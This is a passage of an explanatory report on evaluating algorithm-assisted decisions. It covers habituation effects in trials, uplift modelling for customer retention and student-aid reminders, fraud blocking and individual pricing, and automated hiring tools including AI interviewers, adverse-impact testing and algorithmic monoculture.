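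A short trial may still mislead, because people change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose measuring four effects. In an invented example, bank analysts who have never had the system make the right decision in 80% of cases. When they first use it, they reach 86%, an immediate effect of 6 points. After six months they fall to 82%, a habituation effect of −4 points, which leaves a global effect of 2 points compared with never having had the system. If the bank then switches it off, they make the right decision in only 76% of cases. This skilling effect of −4 points means they have become worse at working without help.

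Many trials can't separate these effects because the same person gets help on some cases, chosen at random, and not on others. An analyst who has come to rely on the system may do badly without it, which would make the system look more useful than it is. The bail trial also provided the score in only some cases. The researchers found no sign that earlier cases influenced later ones, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect any influence.

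Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning people instead of cases. Some analysts would have the system throughout, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different dates. Getting a precise answer this way usually takes more analysts than assigning cases, and a small fraud team may not have enough. But because some analysts lose the system, the bank can see how well they cope without it, which it needs to know if it keeps analysts partly as a safeguard against the system failing.

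## Customers: does a risk score show whom to contact?

The bail and hiring studies compare how well people and algorithms predict an outcome. When a company decides which customers to contact, a person or an algorithm can predict the outcome well and still pick the wrong customers.

A phone company that wants to lose fewer customers usually starts with a churn model, which uses records of calls, bills and complaints to score each current customer's risk of leaving. The company then sends a discount or a gift to the customers with the highest scores. But the scores estimate what customers will do if the company leaves them alone, and to decide whom to contact, it needs to know how contact would change what they do. Contact can even prompt a customer to cancel, for example by reminding him of a second line he had forgotten he was paying for.

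### What the offer changes

For a retention offer, uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(stays with the offer) − P(stays without the offer)

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customers in two groups of 500 and can afford 500 offers. Each offer costs 5, and each customer who stays is worth 100.

| | Likely leavers | Likely stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave without an offer | 60% | 20% |
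| Leave with an offer | 58% | 10% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 10 points |
| Customers kept by 500 offers | 10 | 50 |
| Value of those customers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the offers | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Result | −1,500 | +2,500 |

A company using a churn model would send all 500 offers to the likely leavers and lose 1,500. The model correctly predicts that these customers are three times as likely to leave as the others. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent the loss, and neither would a manager who carefully checked each score, unless she also asked how the offer affects customers. An offer costs 5 and keeping a customer is worth 100, so an offer pays for itself when the uplift, the reduction in the customer's chance of leaving, is above 5 percentage points. If the company could afford to contact everybody, it would gain only 1,000, because losses on the likely leavers would offset most of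 the gains on the others.

Uplift in the number of customers kept can also be a misleading measure if some customers are worth more than others. If each likely leaver were worth 600, contacting that group would gain 3,500 and become the better choice. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by the profit that contacting them would add, after the cost of the offer. In two field experiments, campaigns based on this approach were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models.

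### How a trial measures uplift

Nobody can observe the uplift for a single customer, because she either gets the offer or doesn't, but a company can estimate it for groups with a randomised trial. Chance alone decides who gets the offer, so customers with and without it are otherwise alike on average, and the difference in the share who stay is an estimate of the average uplift. Making the same comparison among customers who share certain features, such as age and contract length, gives an estimate for that kind of customer.

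Few customers share all of their features, so a model has to estimate uplift for combinations of features that few or no customers in the trial have. A simple uplift model combines two ordinary prediction models, one fitted to customers who got the offer and one to customers who didn't. The difference between their predictions is the estimated uplift. Another method, the causal forest, looks for differences in uplift directly. It draws thousands of random samples from the trial and divides each one repeatedly, choosing the divisions that best separate customers who responded strongly to the offer from those who responded little. To score a new customer, it finds the trial customers who most often landed in the same subgroup as her and compares those who got the offer with those who didn't.

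Estimating uplift takes a lot of data. Suppose the company tests its offer on 500 customers from each group, giving it to half of them. The likely leavers' true uplift is 2 points, but the company's estimate would have a margin of error of almost 9 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in uplift between the two groups, it would need about 900 customers with the offer and 900 without it in each group. A real model has to distinguish between many more than two groups.

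*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) tested four uplift methods on data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an advertisement to randomly chosen users. The fifth of users whom the best method ranked highest accounted for about 78% of the advertisement's effect. But when the researchers used a causal forest to put a confidence interval on each person's uplift, 98% of the estimates were uncertain. A model may therefore identify a large group that responds more than average even when its estimates for individuals are uncertain.

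### Retention offers that failed

In two field experiments, Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, found that the customers at the highest risk of leaving were not necessarily the best ones to target. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices, and a wireless company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, choosing customers by their response to the offer lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with choosing them by risk. Targeting the customers most likely to leave sometimes increased churn.

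Neither company tested the two rules against each other. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison comes from simulations on the two sets of data. With data from a randomised trial, a researcher can take the customers a rule would have chosen and compare those randomly assigned to get the offer with those who weren't. The method is sound as long as the researcher tests the rule on customers whose records weren't used to build it.

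Contacting customers can make them more likely to leave, even when the offer is a good one. Iyengar and Schleicher's *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* describes a trial in which a wireless company encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. The trial involved 65,000 customers in South America, according to PR Newswire's *When It Comes to Retaining Your Customers*. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers encouraged to switch left, compared with 6% of the control group. The study found support for two explanations, that the campaign made customers less inclined to stay put and that it drew potential leavers' attention to their past usage. The campaign may still have helped some of those who left, if they found a better deal elsewhere.

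In a more recent example, an online subscription service had been messaging customers with low retention scores. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports that some groups responded badly to these messages, and that selecting customers with an uplift model worked better. *Segment Discovery* (2024), which appears to describe the same trial, estimates that messaging the right 6.5% of customers would raise retention by 3.9% compared with messaging nobody, 2.8% compared with messaging everybody, and 2.35% compared with the old score-based rule.

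Those gains look too large. If 80% of customers would stay without a message, a 3.9% rise means about three more staying in every 100. The company would have sent only six or seven messages per 100 customers, so almost one in two would have to keep someone who would otherwise have left. The researchers picked the rule with the best estimated result, and a rule can rank first partly by luck. The direction of the result fits Ascarza's findings, but a company shouldn't budget for an effect of that size.

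Risk is sometimes a good guide. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a trial in which a temporary discount for subscribers reduced churn most among the 10% at highest risk. This is consistent with Ascarza's claim that high-risk customers are not always the best targets. A company also can't assume that its safest customers are always the best ones to contact.

### Reminders about student aid

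The most detailed comparison is in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023), which analysed two trials at the City University of New York. US students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the priority deadline. In the trials, randomly chosen community-college students received texts and emails reminding them to renew. The reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

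If the university could remind only half of its students, it might well choose those with the lowest predicted chance of applying, because they seem to need the most help. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data, which had a large control group, to compare rules for choosing which students to remind. They estimated how much of the benefit of reminding everybody each rule would achieve.

| How the university chooses half of the students | Share of the full benefit |
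|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of applying | Less than a third |
| At random | Half |
| Highest uplift, estimated by a causal forest | About 68% |
| Highest uplift, estimated from the predicted chance of applying | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need help most worked considerably worse than sending them to students chosen at random. Many of the students who seemed neediest were probably not going to apply whatever they were sent. Students who had already dropped out when the reminders went out responded less, and enrolment alone separated strong from weak responders about as well as the causal forest did.

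The rule in the last row assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same number. If that number is 1.5, a student with a 5% chance rises to about 7%, one with a 50% chance rises to 60%, and one with a 95% chance rises to just under 97%. The rule therefore favours students in the middle. It requires very little information from the trial, since it uses only a prediction of who would apply anyway and one figure for the strength of the reminder. The causal forest must estimate a separate effect for each kind of student, which leaves more room for error. The causal forest's 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 77% and the simpler rule's from 67% to 84%. Because these intervals overlap, the evidence that targeting the least likely applicants was a mistake is stronger than the evidence that either uplift rule is better than the other.

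The simple rule could fail elsewhere. If a reminder annoyed some students into not applying, a single multiplier could not describe its effect on everyone. Athey and colleagues found no evidence of this in their study, but the phone company that recommended cheaper plans did lose customers by contacting them.

### When an ordinary prediction is good enough

A company can sometimes choose well without trial data. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that choosing whom to contact doesn't require an accurate estimate of the effect. In the invented example, an offer is worthwhile if the uplift is above 5 points. If a customer's true uplift is 10, an estimate of 25 leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 4 leads to the wrong one despite being much closer to the truth.

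A company's own targeting often makes its estimates of advertising's effect too high. If a shop advertises to likely buyers, people who see the advertisement will buy more than people who don't, partly because they were going to buy anyway. A model fitted to these records will count those purchases as an effect of the advertisement. But if the advertisement works best on likely buyers, the estimates are most exaggerated for the people it affects most, and the shop still advertises to the right people. The shop also has far more records from ordinary business than it could get from a trial, so chance affects the estimates less.

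Fernández-Loría and Provost show that a model which ignores the effect of an advertisement can beat one that estimates it. They used data on almost 14 million Criteo users, 85% of whom had been randomly chosen to see an advertisement. One model estimated how much the advertisement raised each user's chance of buying. The other predicted who would buy without seeing it, and was trained only on the 15% who hadn't seen it. When they tested both on users held back from training, targeting with the second model worked at least as well, however many people were targeted. This also limits what the 2026 comparison on Criteo data shows. Its 3.9-fold advantage is over random choice, which an ordinary prediction of who will buy might also have beaten.

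Ordinary prediction should help a company choose whom to contact when the people most likely to buy are also the most responsive to contact, when purchases are easier to predict than responses, and when the company needs only to rank customers. It has done badly in customer retention, where contacting customers can prompt them to leave.

It is hard to know in advance which situation applies. In the student-aid trial, reminding the students most likely to apply would have worked well, while reminding the least likely would have worked terribly. Athey and colleagues thought either rule could have seemed plausible before the trial. A company that wants to use a risk score should therefore test it on a random sample of customers first. This takes much less data than building an uplift model, because the company only has to measure the effect on the people its rule would choose.

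### Why some customers must get no offer

The trial has to continue after the system goes into use. Suppose the phone company from the invented example now sends offers to all of its likely stayers and none of its likely leavers. Its records will show that 10% of customers with an offer leave, compared with 60% of those without one. A manager could easily conclude that the offer cuts churn by 50 points, when it cuts it by 10. Under the old rule, the offer would have seemed to drive people away, because 58% of customers with an offer would have left, compared with only 20% of those without one.

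To keep measuring the offer's effect, the company has to withhold it from a random few of the customers it would normally contact. Withholding it from 50 of the 500 would lose five customers worth 500 in total and save 250 in offers, so the comparison would cost 250 per campaign. Fifty people are too few to learn much from, but repeating this monthly would give the company 600 after a year. The company should also send the offer to a random few of the people the model passes over. Otherwise it would never discover that, say, a rival's price rise had made the likely leavers easier to keep.

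Companies have an incentive to stop keeping a comparison group once a system seems to work. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes a model for choosing promotions that the delivery service iFood tested on lapsed customers. Compared with a segment-based method, the model raised the share who ordered by 1% and cut the cost of promotions by 6%. iFood then rolled it out to all lapsed customers. If they all now get the promotion the model picks, iFood can no longer tell whether the advantage lasts.

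### Blocking payments and setting prices

Fraud blocking avoids most of these problems because the bank knows what its action does. If it blocks a fraudulent payment, the money doesn't leave the account, so besides the costs, the bank needs little more than a good estimate of the chance of fraud. The practical case for automation is also strong. There are far too many payments for people to read, each needs an answer within seconds, and the bank usually learns within weeks which approved payments were fraudulent.

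Most mistakes are also easy to undo. Suppose the bank lets cardholders release a blocked payment by tapping a button on their phone, which reduces the cost of stopping an honest payment from 20 to 5. If a missed fraud still costs 180, the threshold falls from 0.10 to about 0.03. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, the bank would now interrupt many more honest customers but miss fewer frauds, at a total cost of 7,780, compared with 9,700 if it kept the old threshold. The bank would also learn from customers' answers what happened in cases it would otherwise know nothing about, unless a fraudster had talked the cardholder into confirming the payment.

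Customers can't always undo a wrongly blocked payment by tapping their phone. A traveller with no signal, for example, may miss the last train while her card is blocked. She needs someone at the bank who can release the payment, but her case doesn't justify having an analyst approve the other 9,999 payments.

In individual pricing, a firm charges each customer what it predicts they will pay. A customer may lose out if that prediction becomes more accurate, whereas a more accurate fraud score benefits both the bank and honest cardholders. Otherwise, individual pricing seems as suitable for automation as fraud scoring, because there are many cases, the firm learns at once whether the customer buys, and it can change the price the next day.

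Suppose 100 people would pay up to 10 a month for a streaming service, another 100 would pay up to 6, and each subscriber costs the firm 1. If the firm has to set one price, it charges 6, because that earns 1,000 a month and charging 10 earns only 900. Each person in the first group then pays 4 less than their limit. If the firm can predict everyone's limit, it charges the first group 10 and the second group 6, earns 1,400, and takes the first group's whole saving. If it wrongly predicts a limit of 7 for someone in the first group, that person still saves 3.

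Individual prices can also help customers. If 160 of the 200 would pay at most 10 and the other 40 at most 6, the best single price is 10, and the 40 don't buy. With individual prices, the firm could sell to them for slightly less than 6 without charging anyone else more. Whether customers gain or lose overall depends on what the firm would otherwise have charged, which they can't know.

Personal discounts are a form of individual pricing. The iFood model learns how each customer's response changes with the size of a promotion, so the company can avoid giving a large one where a small one would do. The 6% saving benefited iFood, but customers received less in promotions while ordering slightly more often. The model assumes, plausibly, that a bigger promotion never makes anyone less likely to order, but *Targeting for long-term outcomes* reports a second trial in which the smallest discounts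 reduced churn the most.

Giving an employee the final say over each price would do little for customers, since the employee works for the firm and has the same reason to charge them more. Limits on the facts a firm may use would protect them better, and lenders that set individual interest rates already have to comply with the law on credit scoring. Competition also helps, because someone who can get a similar service elsewhere for 7 won't pay 10, however accurately the firm has predicted the most she would pay. It protects her much less when only one flight will get her to a funeral.

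## Hiring: what automated screening and interviewing do

Applying elsewhere helps a rejected job applicant less if the next employer uses the same screening software. She may not know that software rejected her, because an application can go through several automated steps before anyone has to read it.

Estimates of how many employers use such software vary widely. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that more than half of US firms and at least 94% of the Fortune 500 use it, whereas Liu and colleagues found only modest use among New Jersey employers. Company size probably explains much of the gap, so applicants to large companies are the most likely to face automated screening.

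### Where an application can end unseen

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment systems, describes hiring as a series of steps, each of which considers only the people passed on by the previous one. So even a perfect ranking model can't help a suitable person whom the search missed. The table lists the usual steps, though an employer may automate only some of them.

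| Step | What the system does | How a candidacy can end unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and search | Chooses who sees a vacancy, or which stored CVs a recruiter sees | The person never hears of the job |
| Reading the CV | Turns the document into fields such as skills and job titles | The software misreads a scan or an unusual job title |
| Filtering | Removes people who fail a fixed requirement | The software treats a missing answer, such as one about the right to work, as a "no" |
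| Ranking | Puts the remaining applicants in order | The recruiter stops reading before reaching her |
| Test or game | Compares her result with a cut-off | She falls just below it |
| Automated interview | Asks questions and records the answers | The call fails, or she gives up |

If each of the six steps wrongly dropped 5% of the suitable applicants who reached it, 26% of them would be gone before a person looked at anything. The employer would be unlikely to notice, because even a recruiter who can tell that a shortlist is weak can't tell that the software dropped a better candidate for describing her last job in words it didn't recognise.

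A low ranking often has the same effect as a rejection. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and view about 106 of them per vacancy, according to Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*

### Learning from past hires

An employer wants to know who would do the job well, but it may train its model to predict something else. A model trained on past offers learns to reproduce recruiters' choices, as the British medical school's program did, and one trained on current staff learns to pick people who resemble them. Current staff are the people who were hired and haven't left, so what they have in common may reflect past recruiters' tastes as much as the demands of the job.

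*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hiring-software company pymetrics screened applicants. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend".

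In an invented example, 80% of a firm's staff are quick at a reaction game, compared with 50% of the people in the database, because past recruiters liked quick talkers. If the model learns from equal numbers of staff and random players from the database, it gives quick applicants a score of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, and slow ones a score of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The firm then turns away every slow applicant, although speed makes no difference to the work.

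The cut-off of 0.5 would be arbitrary here. If the model had been trained on twice as many random players as staff, quick applicants would have scored 0.44 and the firm would have rejected everyone. Because the score measures how closely an applicant resembles staff, not their chance of doing well, an employer can't work out a cut-off from the costs of its mistakes the way the bank does.

An employer could use its best performers as the examples. That would help somewhat, but the model would still compare them with people outside the organisation instead of with weaker colleagues, so it would also learn traits that the best performers share with the rest of the staff.

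Later performance is a better target than resemblance. The formulas that beat experts in Kuncel and colleagues' comparison predicted outcomes of that kind, so their success is little evidence that a model predicting resemblance would do as well. But a firm has performance records only for the people it hired, so the selective-labels problem applies here too.

### Candidates unlike anyone the firm has hired

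A firm that has rarely interviewed people from a certain background knows little about how they would perform. An ordinary model still gives each of them a single best estimate of performance. If that estimate is low, the firm never interviews them and never finds out whether it was right. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed a CV-screening algorithm to avoid this problem. It ranks applicants by how good they might plausibly turn out to be, which favours those the firm has little evidence about.

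For example, a firm may have interviewed 200 business graduates and made offers to 60, but interviewed only ten music graduates and made offers to two. It would estimate success rates of 30% for business graduates and 20% for music graduates. But with only ten interviews, the music graduates' true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, while the business graduates' rate is unlikely to be above 36%. An ordinary model would always pick business graduates. An exploring algorithm would pick music graduates until more interviews had narrowed the range of plausible rates. If 20 of the first 100 music graduates got offers, the top of their range would fall to 28%, and the algorithm would return to business graduates. The extra 90 interviews would have produced nine fewer offers than interviews with business graduates. If music graduates instead turned out to succeed 40% of the time, the firm would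 have found a better source of staff.

Li, Raymond and Bergman tested their idea by simulating which past applicants different algorithms would have chosen to interview. According to Avery and colleagues' summary, the algorithms would have chosen people with greater hiring potential than those the recruiters chose. The simulation had to estimate how applicants would have fared in interviews they never had. Hiring potential also isn't the same as job performance. An algorithm that explores to find people who will get offers learns whom the firm's interviewers like, and their preferences may be part of the problem.

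### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

Screening software scores information that applicants have already given. Newer systems also collect information by interviewing applicants over the phone. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a trial that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to speak to a human recruiter, speak to an AI voice agent, or choose between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and the study found no decline in the productivity of those hired.

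An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), describes the setting. A recruitment firm was filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines for 43 client accounts. Recruiters and the AI followed the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a recruiter made the decision using the test results and the interview. The table converts the results into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

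| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Were still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

The AI group had about ten more offers and about ten more job starts per 1,000 applicants. The share of offers that led to a job start rose from 65% to 68%, whereas one would expect it to fall if recruiters had simply become more lenient. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still in the job a month later, so the AI group had more people still employed at that point only because more had started.

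The evidence on productivity is more limited. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that only some hires had performance records, and that the three measures covered different workers and months. In those records, Jabarian and Henkel found no statistically significant or economically meaningful difference in productivity.

The researchers attribute the AI's results to more consistent interviews. The AI covered at least ten topics in 50% of its interviews, compared with 25% for the recruiters. But the trial also changed the recruiters' role. They judged AI interviews without having taken part in them, which may have made them fairer, or less put off by an awkward start, than when they judged interviews they had conducted themselves. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, applicants could also book an AI interview sooner. Because people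 in this market apply to several recruitment firms at once, that speed might explain some of the extra job starts.

The AI broke down in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue. It achieved its results despite these failures, but individual applicants could still have missed out on a job because of them. eWeek also reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. Recruiters can still save time overall because they no longer conduct the interviews. For example, if a recruiter used to spend 15 minutes on an interview and five on reviewing it, and now spends ten on the review, her time per applicant falls from 20 minutes to ten.

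Most applicants seemed not to mind the AI. Of those who had a choice, 78% picked it, although the AI called anyone who was slow to choose and asked for their preference. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. In a survey that only 14% of those invited completed, 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of the human group.

The AI gathered evidence and people judged it, so none of this shows that a system can choose whom to hire. Jabarian confirmed on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that applicants in the AI group never spoke to a person, but a person still read or heard what they had said. The firm did use an algorithm to reject some online applicants before the interview. The algorithm gave them an "engagement score" for how much detail they had entered in a form, and the firm turned away anyone below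 a threshold. The trial compared interviewers, so it can't show whether that score removed good candidates.

The jobs were also unusually well suited to this approach. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that current voice AI probably works best for structured jobs with many applicants. He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* examined 40 works on recruitment systems in detail, and none showed that a system could safely make the final decision.

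### What an AI interview adds to a CV

In the Philippine trial, everyone had an interview of some kind. Many employers use CVs to choose a few finalists and interview only those, so an AI interview gives them information they would not otherwise have. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested how useful this information is. Their AI interviewed applicants for junior technical jobs for 30 to 40 minutes, set a short coding task and rated each skill the job required.

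In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw either the AI's report or only the CV and a score based on it. A hiring manager interviewed everyone on either shortlist without knowing which group each applicant came from. Among those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 34), so the report probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

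The second experiment tested the AI interview as a requirement in a normal hiring process with 34,493 applications. The difference was 20 points, but the interval runs from about −3 to 43. Together, the experiments make a benefit likely.

One reason seems to be that applicants exaggerate. About 21% of those who completed the AI interview in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill of which the AI found no sign. A human expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether an applicant had any ability in a skill. In older data from the same platform, the AI's report also improved predictions of who would pass the final interview. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. Junior candidates have shorter CVs, so an interview can add more.

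Passing a hiring manager's interview, like receiving a job offer in the past, reflects an employer's judgement of a candidate. The study did not track anyone's performance at work, and two of its four authors work for micro1, the company that makes the system.

Avery and colleagues advertised technology jobs in the US and had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later, they looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and clustered in the middle of the scale, and an applicant's first answer affected how they judged all the later ones. The AI also gave women and people from underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than recruiters did, and the share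 of women on a shortlist based on its scores was over 10 percentage points higher.

Those results favour the AI, but career success partly depends on other employers' decisions. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform at the time. If other employers later screened some of the applicants with the same tool, its scores would predict who got hired partly because they influenced those hiring decisions.

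### The applicants who give up

An automated interview costs the employer almost nothing per person, so the employer can require one from every applicant. In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, the people who completed the interview spent a total of roughly 650 hours on it, for four advertised positions. About three quarters of those invited didn't complete it.

The employer may not mind losing people who weren't keen. In the second experiment, 16% of those who skipped the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn five months later, compared with 21% of those who took it and failed. Aka and colleagues see this as a sign that the people who took it were looking harder for work. Qualifications and other recorded characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

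More worryingly, Avery and colleagues found that about 85% of applicants continued when they faced no interview, compared with about 68% when they had to take a live online interview with a person and about 40% when they had to record answers with no interviewer present. Recorded interviews put off many of the most qualified applicants. Someone with good prospects elsewhere has little reason to record answers for an employer that has not yet given her any of its time. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. People thought the process less fair and assumed that an employer using it had invited more competitors. The other two studies used conversational AI rather than one-way recordings, which may explain part of the difference in results.

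Applicants who drop out also complicate any claim about fairness. An employer can end up with fewer women even when its tool scores women generously, if enough of them drop out before being scored.

### Gender balance at a Danish job portal

The Jobindex study compares men's and women's chances at several stages of a search. When a Jobindex recruiter starts work on a vacancy, an algorithm recommends a list of candidates. She can work through the list and then search for more people herself, or ignore the list and search from the start. She can't see candidates' names, photographs or gender. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from 2023 to 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates.

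The researchers compared the selection rates of qualified women and qualified men at each stage: the CVs that recruiters viewed, those they clicked on and the people they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Limiting the comparison to qualified people matters because a list for a nursing job will contain mostly women even if the recruiter searches fairly.

Lists of candidates that recruiters made on their own were more balanced than the algorithm's recommendations, and became more balanced the more the recruiters deliberated. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for other candidates. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining the recommendations with recruiters' own searches is better than using either alone.

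Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard a vacancy looked or its industry. Vacancies where they used the recommendations may therefore have differed from the rest in ways that also affect gender balance. Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. Its algorithm learns from whether candidates responded well to being contacted, which is a reasonable target for a firm that wants replies but reveals little about who would be good at the job. The study also measures only gender balance, which a recruiter could improve by adding women who have little chance of an offer.

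### How acceptable totals can hide a disparity

US regulators use a similar comparison for whole groups of applicants. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantial disadvantage for a group, provided that chance is an unlikely explanation. To check this, an analyst calculates

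z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a model recommends 45 of 100 Black applicants and 180 of 300 white applicants. The selection rates are 45% and 60%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. The overall rate p is 0.5625 and z is −2.6, so this counts as adverse impact. If the model had recommended 9 of 20 Black applicants and 36 of 60 white applicants, the ratio would be the same, but z would be −1.2, which is too close to zero to rule out chance.

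Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No other group's ratio fell below 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar totals and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

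But nobody applies to all positions together. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. Totals can conceal this. Suppose a second employer had the same numbers of applicants as the one above, and its model recommended 66 of 100 Black applicants and 180 of 300 white ones. The two employers' models together would recommend 55.5% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones, a ratio of 0.93, although the first employer's ratio would still be 0.75. The second employer's higher recommendation rate for Black applicants would help those the first turned away only if they applied there too.

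Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false positives. The 10.6% figure includes a correction that limits these to an expected 5% of flagged positions; without it, the figure would be 17.6%. Among Black applicants, 31% applied to at least one flagged position. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed screening. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

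The games had no questions about race and didn't show anyone applicants' names, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model it built. Some disparities remained, possibly because the people who applied for a particular job differed from those on whom pymetrics had checked the model, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

About 60% of applicants have no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their count too low, since they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. But people who state their race may differ from those who don't, so the true rate in the tested positions could be higher or lower. Adverse impact can justify investigating an employer, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The study has no measure of job performance, so it can't show whether the games picked better workers or whether a fairer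 model would have served the employers equally well.

### Rejected by all ten

Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues examined whether it leads the same people to fail everywhere. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4% for all ten.

They compared such figures with what would happen if each position's decision were independent of the others. If position j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, the chance of rejection by all k positions is then

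(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If that rate had applied to every position and the decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. People who apply to ten positions might favour selective employers, but independent decisions would produce the 4% figure only if the rejection rate for each position were about 72%.

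Different employers' decisions were linked because an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so poor results counted against her with every pymetrics client she applied to in that time. In addition, 42 of the models served more than one employer. Someone rejected by one of these employers was certain to be rejected by the others that used the same model, although few people in the data applied to such a pair.

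However, rejections can also be linked because some applicants are weaker than others. For example, ten employers might share no software and judge every applicant independently. If a fifth of applicants lack a skill that all the jobs need, and each employer rejects 85% of that group and 31% of the rest, the average rejection rate is again 41.8%. Nearly 4% of people who applied to all ten employers would be rejected by every one, as would about 11% of those who applied to only four. These results are close to the real ones, even though the example involves no monoculture.

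Bommasani and colleagues reply that they found no such link in a different set of data. In an earlier experiment, researchers had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies, and the employers' responses were almost exactly as independent as the formula assumes. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for employers to agree about. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 4% is due to the shared software and how much to real differences between applicants. Separating the two would require a record of how rejected applicants later performed at work.

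In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but people apply for far fewer jobs than that, and most in the data had applied for only one. When the researchers limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried for, the chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with ten if decisions were independent. Even a recommendation only put applicants in a pool that a recruiter might review.

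It is unclear how often "do not recommend" led to rejection, because the study has no data on employers' final decisions. Each position received 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters probably ignored most people the models did not recommend. Earlier research found that when there are fewer applications, recruiters still shortlist 18–31% of people whom an algorithm ranks in the bottom half.

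### Language models that rank CVs

The pymetrics models always gave the same score to the same game results. An employer can now ask a general language model to rank a batch of CVs, but the ranking may depend on the order in which the CVs appear.

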